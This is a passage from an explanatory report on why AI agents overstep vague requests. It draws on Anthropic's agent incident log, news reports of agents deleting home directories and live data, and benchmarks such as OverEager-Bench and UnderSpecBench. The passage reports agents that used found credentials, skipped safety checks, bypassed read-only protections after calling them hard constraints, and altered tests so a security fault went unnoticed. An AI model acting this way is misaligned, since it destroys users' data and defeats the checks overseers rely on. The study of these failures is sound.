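Chlapanis and colleagues had each model list four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 nouns. A second model sorted the answers into four groups: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and associations between words. For each group, the researchers then checked whether the nouns that drew many such answers from people also drew many from the model. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.38, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.97, the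 correlation expected between two separate groups of people. The models produced more word associations and fewer emotions and internal states than people did, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

The models then rated nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 named dimensions, including emotion, morality and colour. The best model reached about 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. Larger models were better at rating but no better at listing. Some of the difference could have come from the different words used in the two tasks, so Chlapanis and colleagues also compared results on the 93 words that appeared in both. On those words, the models reached 78.4 per cent of the human ceiling when rating named dimensions and 31.8 per cent when listing properties freely.

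An agent might have a similar weakness. If asked, it would presumably say that the only copy of a live system's credentials is precious, but when told to tidy the folder, it might delete that file without considering whether anyone could replace it. This is only a hypothesis, since Chlapanis and colleagues tested nouns and gave their models no files, tools or goals.

There are reasons to doubt that the result carries over. Rating a word for emotion is a narrower task than choosing four properties from everything one could mention, and a model that chooses differently from people may not have overlooked anything important. The listing task also gave the models no purpose. A request to tidy up does, and it might lead a model to consider whether an item can be replaced, just as the stories helped Barsalou's students. An agent may also reason at length before it acts, giving it more chances to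 consider the problem.

The hypothesis has some indirect support. Xu and colleagues warn that models don't necessarily draw on their conceptual representations when they generate text, and Qwen3's clues improved when the researchers made it consider how a listener would respond. But in both the party game and the noun study, the models were producing words rather than deciding what to do with an object.

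*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) offers a framework for stating the hypothesis more exactly. It describes how two collaborators can understand the same request differently. In one example, a client asks a designer to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The designer thinks of bright colours and cartoons, but the client wants less text and bolder shapes. If the designer hasn't considered the amount of text, it is a missing attribute. If the designer has considered it but wants a different amount, the two disagree about its value. They may also agree about the value but disagree about how important it is.

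An agent that deletes .env.old, the only copy of the credentials, may never have considered whether anyone could replace the file, may have wrongly assumed that another copy existed, or may have given the loss too little weight. The hypothesis concerns only the first error, where the agent overlooks an attribute, in this case replaceability. A reminder to consider whether each file is replaceable should help with that error, but it would help much less if the agent had already checked and reached the wrong answer.

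### Learning somebody's sorting rules

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes a household tidying robot that learns from a few examples where a person keeps things. Someone might tell it that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while black and dark purple shirts go in the closet. A language model summarizes these examples as a rule (light clothes in the drawer, dark clothes in the closet) and applies it to new objects.

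In a test on 96 written scenarios with 672 new objects, the method, using a version of GPT-3, put 91.2 per cent of the objects where the person wanted them. Without the person's examples, the same model placed only 45.6 per cent correctly. Its choices were sensible but didn't match that person's habits, which can't be inferred from general knowledge.

About a quarter of the scenarios involved sorting by function, such as separating winter clothes from summer clothes. These come closest to goal-derived categories.

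| Wu and colleagues' method for placing new objects | All scenarios | Sorting by function |
|---|---|---|
| Put it with the nearest object in a fixed taxonomy | 67.5% | 61.4% |
| Have the model go straight from examples to answers | 78.5% | 75.7% |
| Put it with the object whose name has the most similar CLIP vector | 83.7% | 85.5% |
| Have the model write a rule, then apply it | 91.2% | 93.9% |

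The fixed taxonomy did badly on function because it places a winter coat close to a summer jacket. The model did 18 percentage points better on function when it wrote the rule first than when it answered directly, a larger gain than for any other way of sorting. It had the same examples in both cases, but writing a rule required it to identify the relevant property before sorting anything. This is consistent with the idea that models can overlook a property they are able to recognise, but it isn't strong evidence, because language models of that period did better on many tasks when they wrote out intermediate steps. Newer models may need the separate step less.

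On a real robot, the system put away 85 per cent of objects correctly. The language model chose the right container for every object the robot located, and the mistakes came from the robot failing to detect, recognise or handle objects.

People also sort objects for reasons other than purpose. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes four reasons for putting an object somewhere: it fits the space, it is easy to reach there, people expect to find it there, or it belongs with other things used for the same task. A frying pan might be kept beside the cooker because people cook there or because no other cupboard is deep enough. A few examples may not show which reason applies, and a robot that guessed wrongly would put the next pan in the wrong place.

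### Whether to put the object away at all

TidyBot was built on the assumption that everything on the floor had to go somewhere. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) criticises earlier tidying methods in general for predicting where each object should go without deciding whether to place it.

In *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied that decision using the example of a carefully built Lego sports car on a messy desk. Most people would leave the car on display, but a robot might take it apart and put the bricks away. From a distance, the robot might not be able to tell the car from an ordinary toy. The researchers photographed 308 objects on 70 real surfaces. For each object, the robot was meant to choose the most appropriate of five actions. For a cup, these could include leaving it in place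 if it was clean, washing it if it was dirty, or tidying the pens inside it.

In their system, GPT-4 first reasoned about how to tidy each object and then asked a question to help it decide, such as whether the car was made of Lego. It also chose an angle for a close-up photograph, and either a vision model or a person used the picture to answer the question. After five rounds, this improved accuracy by 27.7 per cent on average over a system that asked no questions. Questions chosen for their relevance to tidying did only about 5 per cent better than factual ones, such as the colour of a cup, and that difference was not statistically significant.

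GPT-4 could therefore raise useful considerations itself when its instructions included a step for doing so. Reviewers judged its reasoning appropriate 87 per cent of the time. But the options in the final choice also helped, because each described a possible state of the object along with the action. The model could learn from an option such as "the cup is chipped or cracked" that damage might matter, whereas an agent working on a folder of files has no such list.

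Developers can also put the relevant considerations into an agent's instructions. In *MessyNav* (2026), a robot navigates cluttered rooms by moving objects aside. The instructions tell a Gemini model to assess separately whether the robot can move an object and whether it should, including whether moving it could damage the robot or its surroundings. This is a sensible precaution, but a robot that behaves well under these instructions might not take damage into account without them.

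Kwon and colleagues' human annotators agreed on the best action only 67 per cent of the time. Some disagreements were matters of taste, such as how dirty a thing has to be before it needs cleaning. In a small follow-up, the researchers added information about the owner's preferences to eight questions that both their system and a person had answered wrongly, and accuracy improved by 86 per cent on average.

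More recent benchmarks allow for such differences. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) collected 110,000 examples of tidying from 72 people and introduced a model that accepts several valid places for one object. *RoboTidy* (2025) lists the acceptable containers for each object in order of preference. Accepting several answers works well for a mug that could go in either of two cupboards, since the owner can easily move it later. It would work less well for deciding whether to keep a file or permanently delete it, even if people were evenly divided.

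## Where overreach comes from

As the five-file folder showed, we can't tell from a deletion alone which mistake an agent made. An agent working from a loose request can go wrong in at least six ways, and any of them could have happened on the charity's shared drive.

| What fails | How it might happen on the charity's drive |
|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The agent frees up disk space, but the manager wanted a new employee to be able to find things |
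| Category drawn too wide | The manager wants rid of old drafts, and the agent includes the current grant application because its name contains "draft" |
| Wrong object chosen | The agent means to delete a copy of the budget and picks the original |
| Relevance taken for permission | The agent rightly concludes that Priya's drafts are clutter and deletes them without asking her |
| Preference carried over | The manager once told the agent not to ask about empty folders, and it now deletes full ones without asking |
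| Slip in execution | The agent decides to delete one subfolder, but its command names the folder above |

### Anthropic's own cases

Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases adapted from that log, along with a program the company built to block such actions.

One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same program. Programmers keep some branches on their own computers (local branches) and others on a server they share with colleagues (remote branches). The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the local ones. This is the clearest published case of a category drawn too wide, and including the remote branches mattered because other people may have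 been using them.

Another user said "cancel my job". A job is a program that someone has submitted to run on a cluster, a group of computers that many people share. The agent looked up the jobs on the cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The request was clear and only one job could have been the right one, so the agent only had to find it. It relied on the similarity of the names when it needed to know who owned the job, which could have belonged to someone else.

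A third agent met an authentication error partway through a task. Instead of asking the user, it searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens, which work much like passwords. Anthropic objects that those tokens may have been issued for a different task. The published case ends with the search, but Anthropic elsewhere describes using a credential the agent happened to find as a typical example of overreach. A working token belongs to the goal-derived category "things that would get me past this error", but nobody has given the agent permission to use it.

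Several other cases in the log follow the same pattern. One agent wanted to share a script for debugging and wrote a command to post it on an outside website, although the user might have considered the script confidential. Another tried to deploy software and, when a preliminary check failed, tried again with an option that skips the check. Both actions would have moved the task forward, but Anthropic's test is whether the user authorised the action, which is stricter than whether the action relates to the user's goal.

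Anthropic distinguishes *overeager behaviour* from *honest mistakes*. An overeager agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. An agent that makes an honest mistake misunderstands the *blast radius* of an action, meaning how far its consequences spread and how hard they are to undo. For example, it might think that a shared database is only for testing or that a colleague's branch is its own. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the agent would have stopped if it had known the facts. The agent with the shared database presumably would have, whereas an overeager agent may know the facts and carry on.

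The distinction is useful, but some of Anthropic's own cases are hard to classify. Anthropic attributes the deletion of remote branches to overeagerness, yet it also says the instruction was "misinterpreted", which means the agent did not fully understand the goal. The agent that tried to cancel the job may have been overeager in acting on a guess, honestly mistaken about whose job it was, or both. Anthropic blocks dangerous actions whatever their cause, even when the agent hasn't misread a request but is following instructions an attacker planted in a file or web page, or pursuing goals of its own. The cause matters more for preventing the next error, because an agent that is wrong about who owns something needs to look it up, while one that already knows the owner needs to ask.

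### Lost files and what caused them

The losses reported in the news are usually much larger than a few branches. Where the cause is public, it is more often a faulty command or a file-system link than an agent's inability to tell what matters to a user, though people often cite these losses as evidence of that inability.

In December 2025, a Mac user lost an entire home directory, the folder that holds a person's documents, desktop and settings. The user had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository (a project folder together with its history), according to Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a copy of the original Reddit post. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation that Claude gave after looking at the log. The agent had run this command:

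rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/

The first part of the command deletes the listed folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation. The last item, ~/, stands for the home directory. The disaster came from this stray item rather than from a misjudged category, although the user's request for a clean-up makes it look like one. No plausible idea of "packages in an old repo" includes somebody's entire home directory. The agent may still have misjudged the other three folders.

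OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a similar problem in July 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Programs find a user's home directory through a setting called $HOME. The model tried to change this setting to point to a temporary directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach. Sottiaux called it an honest mistake, but Anthropic's scheme uses that phrase somewhat differently. The model had confused two directories while carrying out its plan, and may not have misjudged how much damage deleting a home directory would do.

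*Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, from Tom's Hardware, attributes another loss to a "variable collision", which normally means that two parts of a program use the same name for different things.

In the largest of these stories by number of files, from September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer later removed the post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, so the details come second-hand. The agent was asked to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, most of this went well, but one job involved rebuilding a test environment that contained *junctions*, which look like folders in Windows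 but lead to folders elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, adds that the agent had written the faulty clean-up script itself. The deletion also damaged the repository, so the developer couldn't restore the files from the project's history.

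Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that the developer had told the agent to change only the copy and leave the original alone. The agent was apparently trying to do that and had the right idea of what to delete, but a file-system link caused it to delete more than that. A better understanding of the developer's wishes would not have helped, since the developer had already stated them and the script didn't recognise the links.

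Choosing the wrong object is a different error from carrying out a command incorrectly, though the two can look alike from outside. Futurism reports that when the developer Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents, to "organize" his wife's desktop, it deleted a folder containing nearly two decades of family photographs. "Organize" is as vague as "tidy up", so an agent could easily have misjudged what belonged where. By Claude's own account, however, it deleted the photographs because its script mistook their folder for a separate, empty one, not because it had judged them worthless. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a similar mix-up, in which the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup.

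The reason Claude deleted William Baude's lecture notes is not public. Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude in November 2026 to update the page numbers in an old set of notes. While he was at lunch, Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) quotes the message Baude found when he returned, in which Claude described the deletion as accidental and told him that nobody could restore the files. However, Baude recovered them through Dropbox.

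Cross suggests that Claude may have misread the instruction, had a bug in its file tools, or been given overly broad permissions. Renumbering pages doesn't require discarding anything, so there was no obvious category of clutter for Claude to misjudge. Claude might have gone too far while clearing up its own temporary files, but that is a guess. The case is a good reason to keep backups, but it provides little evidence for any particular account of how agents interpret requests.

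The loss at the software company PocketOS in 2026 looks more like overreach. According to Cross, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on a Claude model, was troubleshooting a staging environment, a test copy of a live system. It came across an infrastructure token and reportedly deleted the company's live data and backups. If the agent used the token simply because it would help, it mistook relevance for permission, as in Anthropic's credential case. It may also have believed that the token affected only the staging environment, which would be an honest mistake about what the token could affect. Cross's account is too short to establish which explanation is right, and both could be true.

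Cross sees the same failure in all three cases: an agent's understanding of words such as "copy" and "don't touch" doesn't reliably translate into safe operations on files. That describes the results fairly, but as an explanation it groups together a script that followed links, a deletion with no published cause and the probable misuse of a token. Cross recommends restricting what the agent can write to, which would have limited the damage in each case. Teaching the agent more about what people value would probably not have protected the 48,000 files.

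None of these incidents clearly shows an agent that looked at a valuable file, understood what it was and judged it to be clutter. Such errors may not be rare, though, because they are harder to notice. A wiped home directory is noticed within minutes and makes the news, whereas Priya might not miss her drafts for a year. Many of the explanations are also the agents' own reconstructions, made after the damage was done. Most of the evidence for misjudged categories comes from Anthropic's log and from controlled tests, such as the one in which Claude Code deleted the only copy of some live credentials from a five-file folder.

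A user can also lose a file when the agent does what it was told. In March 2026, Rowe (2026) asked Claude to export a slide deck as a PDF and put it in the same folder as the source file. The export overwrote a PDF with the same name that was already in the folder. Rowe blames himself, saying the prompt was clear and he hadn't thought carefully enough about what he was asking. That seems slightly generous to the agent. Saving a file was within scope, but destroying another one was a side effect, and the agent could have checked whether the name was already in use.

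### When the user wants one tidy result

A clearer example of a misunderstood goal comes from research on *computer-use agents*, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to create an account with limited privileges on a machine that people log into remotely. The agent switched on password logins for the whole machine, which made it easier to attack. It did this deliberately, because a slight ambiguity in the instruction led it to think the task required it. One could also say that the agent drew the category of affected accounts too wide, but its change also worked against the user's purpose, which was to restrict access.

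Jones and colleagues exclude slips from their definition of unintended behaviour. If an agent understands that the user wants to keep a file but clicks "Delete" instead of "Save", they count this as a general mistake, which they expect better models to make less often. They distinguish slips from unintended behaviour by reading the reasoning the agent wrote as it worked, though they acknowledge that this may not reflect how the model reached its decision. It is still better evidence than an apology the agent writes afterwards, which is all the public has for several of the lost-file cases.

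Jones and colleagues built a system to find harmful behaviour by agents, starting with harmless tasks from an existing benchmark. A language model suggests something that could plausibly go wrong and rewords the task slightly to make it more likely, while keeping the request realistic and innocent. The system then runs the agent, looks at what it did and revises the wording. This produced hundreds of examples. When the researchers grouped the wordings behind the harmful behaviour, 31 cases, or 35.6 per cent, asked for a clean final state. Because the system was searching for wordings that cause trouble, this figure doesn't measure how much real overreach begins with a wish for tidiness, but the cases do show that such a wish can be risky even when nobody intends any harm.

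Suppose a user has twelve monthly spreadsheets and asks an agent to combine them, adding, "I just want one clean file at the end." Until the agent combines them, the spreadsheets are the most important files in the folder. Afterward, they seem to duplicate the combined file, and the folder won't contain just the one file the user described until they are gone. The agent can therefore conclude that it should delete the originals, even if it knows exactly what they are.

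By default, most requests don't affect things they don't mention. An agent asked to fix a typo in one document has no reason to touch the others. A request for "just one file" in a folder reverses that default because it describes the end state by what it excludes, so everything the user didn't mention becomes a candidate for removal. In Barsalou's terms, the ideal is a folder with no files except the result, and an original spreadsheet violates that ideal as much as a temporary file does. A description of the finished folder doesn't include the reasons for keeping the originals, such as the comments in their margins or the lack of any other copy.

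The originals are also only redundant if the agent combined them correctly. If it dropped a column or garbled the dates, the originals are the only record of the missing information, and deleting them removes the easiest way to find the error. If the stakes were the same as for the credentials file, the agent would have to be about 99 per cent sure that the new file was complete before deleting anything.

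Some users who ask for one clean file want the originals deleted, so deleting them is within scope. Others use the same words to describe the file they plan to send to an accountant and haven't thought about the folder. An agent that moved the originals into a subfolder would satisfy nearly everyone in the second group and inconvenience the first very little.

### A preference carried over from another task

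An agent can also interpret a request correctly and then apply the wrong user preference to it. Many agents now keep a memory between sessions by writing themselves notes. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens when a remark about a trivial chore ends up in those notes.

The experiment began with 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as revoking an unused access token or emptying a scratch folder. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, the user pushed back with one of six phrasings, which gave 120 combinations of chore and phrasing for each model. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note about the user. In one session with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the chore was to delete a to-do file and the user said, "Just handle it, don't ask." The agent wrote that the user "prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts" and wants it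 to handle tasks directly, but didn't mention the to-do file in the note.

Liang and colleagues then loaded such notes into new sessions with much more serious tasks. A language model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the new tasks at 9. In 200 of the scenarios, half about coding and half about everyday life, the agent could discover a reason to check with the user before acting. The instructions for these sessions told the agent to be careful with risky or irreversible actions. For comparison, some sessions used a full transcript of the chore instead of the note. The table shows how often each model went ahead without asking, averaged across the coding and everyday scenarios.

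| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | The agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

In another 100 scenarios, the agent had no user to ask but could run an optional check that would reveal the problem. In one of these, a user asked the agent to cancel a duplicate enrolment appointment. Without the note about the to-do file, the agent compared the two bookings in all ten runs, found that they were for different people and cancelled neither. With the note, it cancelled one straight away in all ten runs, and a family member lost the last available appointment before a deadline. The user had asked only for fewer questions, but the agent also skipped checks that would not have interrupted anyone. With notes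 of this kind, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the necessary check in 66 per cent of the coding scenarios in this set.

The error can enter at two points. Liang and colleagues write sc(H) for the situations to which the user's original remark applies, where H is the history of the session, and sc(m) for the situations that the note m covers as written. The agent has written too broad a note if

sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅,

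meaning that the note covers at least one situation that the remark did not. "Don't ask before deleting this to-do file" applies to one file on one occasion, while "prefers decisive action" applies to everything. The agent can also read too much into a note, or into a transcript, by acting on it in a situation outside sc(m).

Both errors occurred. Liang and colleagues had a model grade the scope of 599 notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission that included irreversible actions affecting others. It rated 93 per cent of the notes as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. But narrow wording gave little protection, since notes in the lower three levels still led to unsafe actions 79 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the broadest. The transcripts also made every model in the table less careful,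 even though they record exactly what the user said and which chore it was about.

People seem to extend agreements more cautiously than the models did, at least in the tangram study, where agreed descriptions carried over less to figures that looked different. The models' notes all came from coding chores, but they affected what the models did in everyday matters such as housing and medical care about as much as in coding, even though deleting a to-do file has very little in common with cancelling somebody's appointment. The comparison is loose because one study measured descriptions and the other measured actions.

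A remark about priorities had a similar effect to a remark about permission. When the user said "you should prioritize speed here", only 32 of 575 notes tied this priority to the current task. Sonnet 4.6 then went ahead without asking in 51 per cent of one set of 100 scenarios and 57 per cent of the other. In one scenario, it tried to fix an unreliable login page by turning on a setting without first opening the configuration, which would have shown that the setting let people in without checking their identity.

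Liang and colleagues designed these scenarios to bring out the problem, and every later task lay outside the scope of the original remark. The rates therefore don't show how often this happens to real users, whose agents choose from many memories instead of loading a single short file. Five of the six models came from Anthropic. The sixth, GPT-5.6, wrote much narrower notes. 15 per cent of them stated a standing rule, compared with 69 to 94 per cent for the Claude models, but its notes also made it less careful. The low figures for Fable 5 suggest that having a memory doesn't inevitably cause the problem.

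In the same study, agents carried over a whole category as well as a preference. They first worked through ten small repairs in which the program was correct and its test was out of date, so the right fix was to update the test. They then worked on 50 programs with the opposite problem, in which a correct test had caught a broken safeguard. In 3 per cent of runs without memory, Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault. With its own notes from the repairs, it did so in 82 per cent. One of the faults gave administrator rights to anyone with an unrecognised role, and across the five Claude models, notes led agents to hide it in 33 of 60 runs.

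"Tests to update" is a goal-derived category, and the agents had learned it from examples in which every failing test needed updating. After only one repair, Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 54 per cent of later runs. Its notes included the rule about failing tests but not the reason for it, that those particular tests were out of date. When it had the full transcripts of all ten repairs instead of its notes, it hid the fault in less than 1 per cent of runs.

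## Benchmarks that leave the limits unsaid

News stories and Anthropic's log show how overreach happens, but not how often. To measure that, researchers give agents ordinary tasks and watch for actions that nobody authorised. To test whether an agent can work out the limits itself, they leave those limits out of the prompt, because listing them would mainly test obedience. The researchers then need another way to decide what the limits are.

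### Traps that a cautious agent avoids

Qu and colleagues wrote down the limits in advance and hid them from the agent. Their benchmark, OverEager-Bench, came out in May 2026 and has 500 scenarios, each with a request, a small set of files and two lists of automatic checks. *Success predicates* test whether the agent did the job, and *trap predicates* test whether it did something the request didn't authorise, such as deleting .env.old from the five-file folder. A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one trap predicate, even if the agent also finished the task.

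The checks depend on a complete record of each run, so Qu and colleagues logged shell commands, collected each harness's own log of edits that bypass the shell, and compared the files before and after. They started from 101 scenarios covering 24 kinds of overreach and made five versions of each, varying the prompt style, the number of files, the amount of distracting material, which traps were active, and how clearly the limits were stated.

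A trap is only useful if caution avoids it. Qu and colleagues therefore scripted a cautious, a moderate and an overeager way of playing each scenario. If T stands for the set of traps that a script sets off, they accepted a scenario only when

T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(overeager), and T(cautious) ≠ T(overeager).

The symbol ⊆ means that every trap in the first set is also in the second. In one clean-up scenario, the cautious script deletes only temporary files and sets off no traps. The moderate script also deletes an old database script, which sets off one trap, and the overeager script deletes two whole folders and sets off two traps.

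Qu and colleagues rejected five of 505 candidates, all of them duplicates, so this test excluded nothing in practice. The scripts also can't show that a trap is fair, because the same researchers defined both the traps and what counts as cautious.

A comparison with human judgment is more informative. Two people reviewed 50 runs, of which the automatic checks had flagged 25. The reviewers agreed with 19 of the 25 flags, a precision of 0.76, and found no overeager runs that the checks had missed. However, they could see the automatic verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

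Qu and colleagues trace the false alarms mainly to scenarios in which a file changes between the agent's check and its action. In one of these scenarios, an empty record of the final files could by itself trigger the trap. These scenarios make up 3 per cent of the benchmark, but in one repeat of the experiment they accounted for about 18 per cent of the overeager runs in Claude Code, so the rates for that harness are probably a little too high.

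### Adding and removing a statement of scope

To test the effect of a stated limit, Qu and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 76 hand-picked scenarios. The prompts were identical except that only one contained a block headed "Scope of consent". They ran both in Claude Code with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager with the statement | Overeager without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
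| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

With GLM-4.6, the number of overeager runs rose from none to 13 out of 76. All three differences were statistically significant, but the rates are not very stable. Another run of MiniMax-M2.7 without the statement gave a rate of 6.6 per cent instead of 21.1 per cent.

The effect was much smaller in the main benchmark, where the other features of the scenarios varied at random. GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4 per cent of runs with no stated limits, 12.2 per cent of those with hints about the limits in a README file, and 11.8 per cent of those with explicitly stated limits. The 2.6-point difference between no stated limits and explicit ones could easily be due to chance, as could the 3.1-point difference for MiniMax-M2.7.

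Qu and colleagues describe this as dilution, but randomising other features shrinks an average effect only if the effect depends on those features. By a rough calculation, the 95 per cent interval for the 2.6-point difference runs from about −5 to +10 points, so the true effect is unlikely to be as large as 17. A statement probably helps more than usual in the 76 scenarios, and Qu and colleagues treat the larger figure as an upper bound.

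Stating the limits explicitly didn't always protect the files, either. In a version of the clean-up scenario with explicit limits, the OpenHands harness, running GLM-4.6, deleted a folder containing a database script that the organisation needed for compliance, even though the folder's README said "do not delete". The agent described the folder and its contents as temporary leftovers.

### Obeying a limit or matching its wording

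Qu and colleagues conclude that when a prompt states the scope, the agent stops inferring limits and starts "pattern-matching declaration text". A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, repeats this interpretation without testing it.

The paired prompts can't establish it, because an agent that fully understood the statement would produce the same result. A new employee whose manager says "delete only the log files" will also make fewer mistakes than one who hears "clean this up". The comparison does show that these agents often failed to infer unstated limits. This supports Qu and colleagues' practical point that a test with the limits written in the prompt can make agents look safer than they would be with real users.

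A better test of the interpretation would change the wording of a limit but keep its meaning. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) did this with eight models and 30 security tasks. They stated each limit once in a casual message and once in a formal brief, and found no significant difference in how often agents crossed it.

Zhu and colleagues found that an instruction to preserve existing code reduced unnecessary editing in all 50 model settings they tried, and paraphrases of it worked too. The instruction is to keep as much of the original code as possible, but it doesn't specify which lines, so the model has to work that out. An agent that only matched familiar phrases would struggle to do this. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that explicit limits also help the separate models that approve or block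 an agent's actions.

Agents obey a stated limit less reliably when it blocks the goal. Caldwell and colleagues designed every task so that the agent could succeed only by crossing the limit, and the models crossed it in 13 to 66 per cent of runs. The researchers regard these rates as an upper bound for tasks that can also be completed within the limit.

Lim and Neo found something similar in ordinary programming. They continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user, whose next request required a change to a read-only file. With no rule about such files, three recent models each bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. An agent might reasonably have taken the protection for a broken setting, so Lim and Neo reran the sessions with a rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With that rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek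 V4 Pro never bypassed the protection.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still broke the rule in 13 sessions. In one of them it described the rule as "a hard constraint" and then reasoned that it needed "to work around it". Kimi evidently understood the words but treated the rule as one more obstacle to finishing the job, so better recognition of scope statements would not fix the problem.

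### Vague targets and dangerous actions

OverEager-Bench changes many features of a request at once, so it is hard to tell which omission causes the trouble. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied three of these features separately. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, appeared in July and covers 69 kinds of software operations task, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert.

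Each task has 32 wordings, which combine four levels of clarity about the user's intent, four levels of certainty about the target, and two levels of blast radius. The description of the target ranges from the full name of one object to a phrase such as "the old one" when several objects fit. The blast radius depends on whether the request places the action somewhere contained or on a shared or live system. The files and the correct action are the same in all 32 versions.

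Automatic checks answer three questions about each run: whether the agent performed the intended action on the right object (I), whether it acted on a wrong object (W), and whether it went further than necessary (O). A run is a safe success only if

I and not W and not O.

If W or O is true, the agent has overstepped, even if it also did what the user wanted.

Among runs in which the agent acted, safe successes fell from 67.9 per cent with the clearest target to 8.6 per cent with the vaguest, while actions on a wrong object rose from 9.6 to 75.1 per cent. Unclear intent had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent. This makes sense because an agent told which branch the user means can often infer what to do with it, whereas an agent told only to delete something has to guess which branch. Agents still acted in 59.5 per cent of runs with the vaguest target, compared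 with 70.9 per cent when the target was exact.

*OverAct* (2026) reports a related pattern in which agents using seven different models looked at more information than the request strictly required. The excess grew sharply as requests became less specific.

Ji and colleagues report in their abstract that 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs crossed at least one boundary, but this counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0 to 46.3 per cent. The second and fourth columns below are calculated from their published rates.

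| Harness and model | Acted | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, runs with action | Asked a question, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 58% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |

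In runs where the agent acted, DeepSeek-v4 overstepped no more often than Haiku, but its rate across all runs was much higher because it nearly always acted. Someone about to send an agent a vague request would want the rate for all runs. Neither rate estimates how often agents overstep in everyday use, since three-quarters of the wordings deliberately leave the target unclear. The table omits the published column for runs in which the agent achieved nothing and crossed no boundary, because its figures are too high to be consistent with the other columns.

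Blast radius, or how widely an action could cause damage, made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when the request described a contained setting and 64.0 per cent when it described a shared or live one. Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but hardly any more when the action sounded dangerous.

Ji and colleagues attribute this to whether the agent has something specific to ask about. An agent that finds four stale branches can list them and ask which one the user means. When a warning that the system is live is left out, the agent has no similar list of options. Very vague intent may cause the same difficulty. Claude Code with Haiku asked more often as the intent became less clear, reaching 63 per cent of runs at the third level. At the vaguest level it asked in only 50 per cent, perhaps because it no longer had anything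 specific to ask.

The explanation is plausible, though Ji and colleagues didn't test it separately. It describes a habit that agents could change. An agent can reasonably ask, "This will affect the live system. Shall I go ahead?" even when it isn't missing any facts.

Greater danger should change whether an agent asks only within a limited range of confidence. Suppose asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1. Under the decision rule introduced earlier, the agent should ask unless it is at least 90 per cent sure of the object when a mistake carries a penalty of 1, or 99.9 per cent sure when the penalty is 100. The greater danger should therefore change its choice only between those two levels. The agent may be surer than that when the target is exact, but when several objects fit the description it is much less sure and should ask regardless of the danger. The fact that agents acted on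 so many requests with the vaguest target is therefore stronger evidence of bad judgment than how much the danger affected their choices.

The agents may also have had little reason to believe the warnings. Because the environment stayed the same, an agent that looked around might have found nothing to confirm that the system was live.

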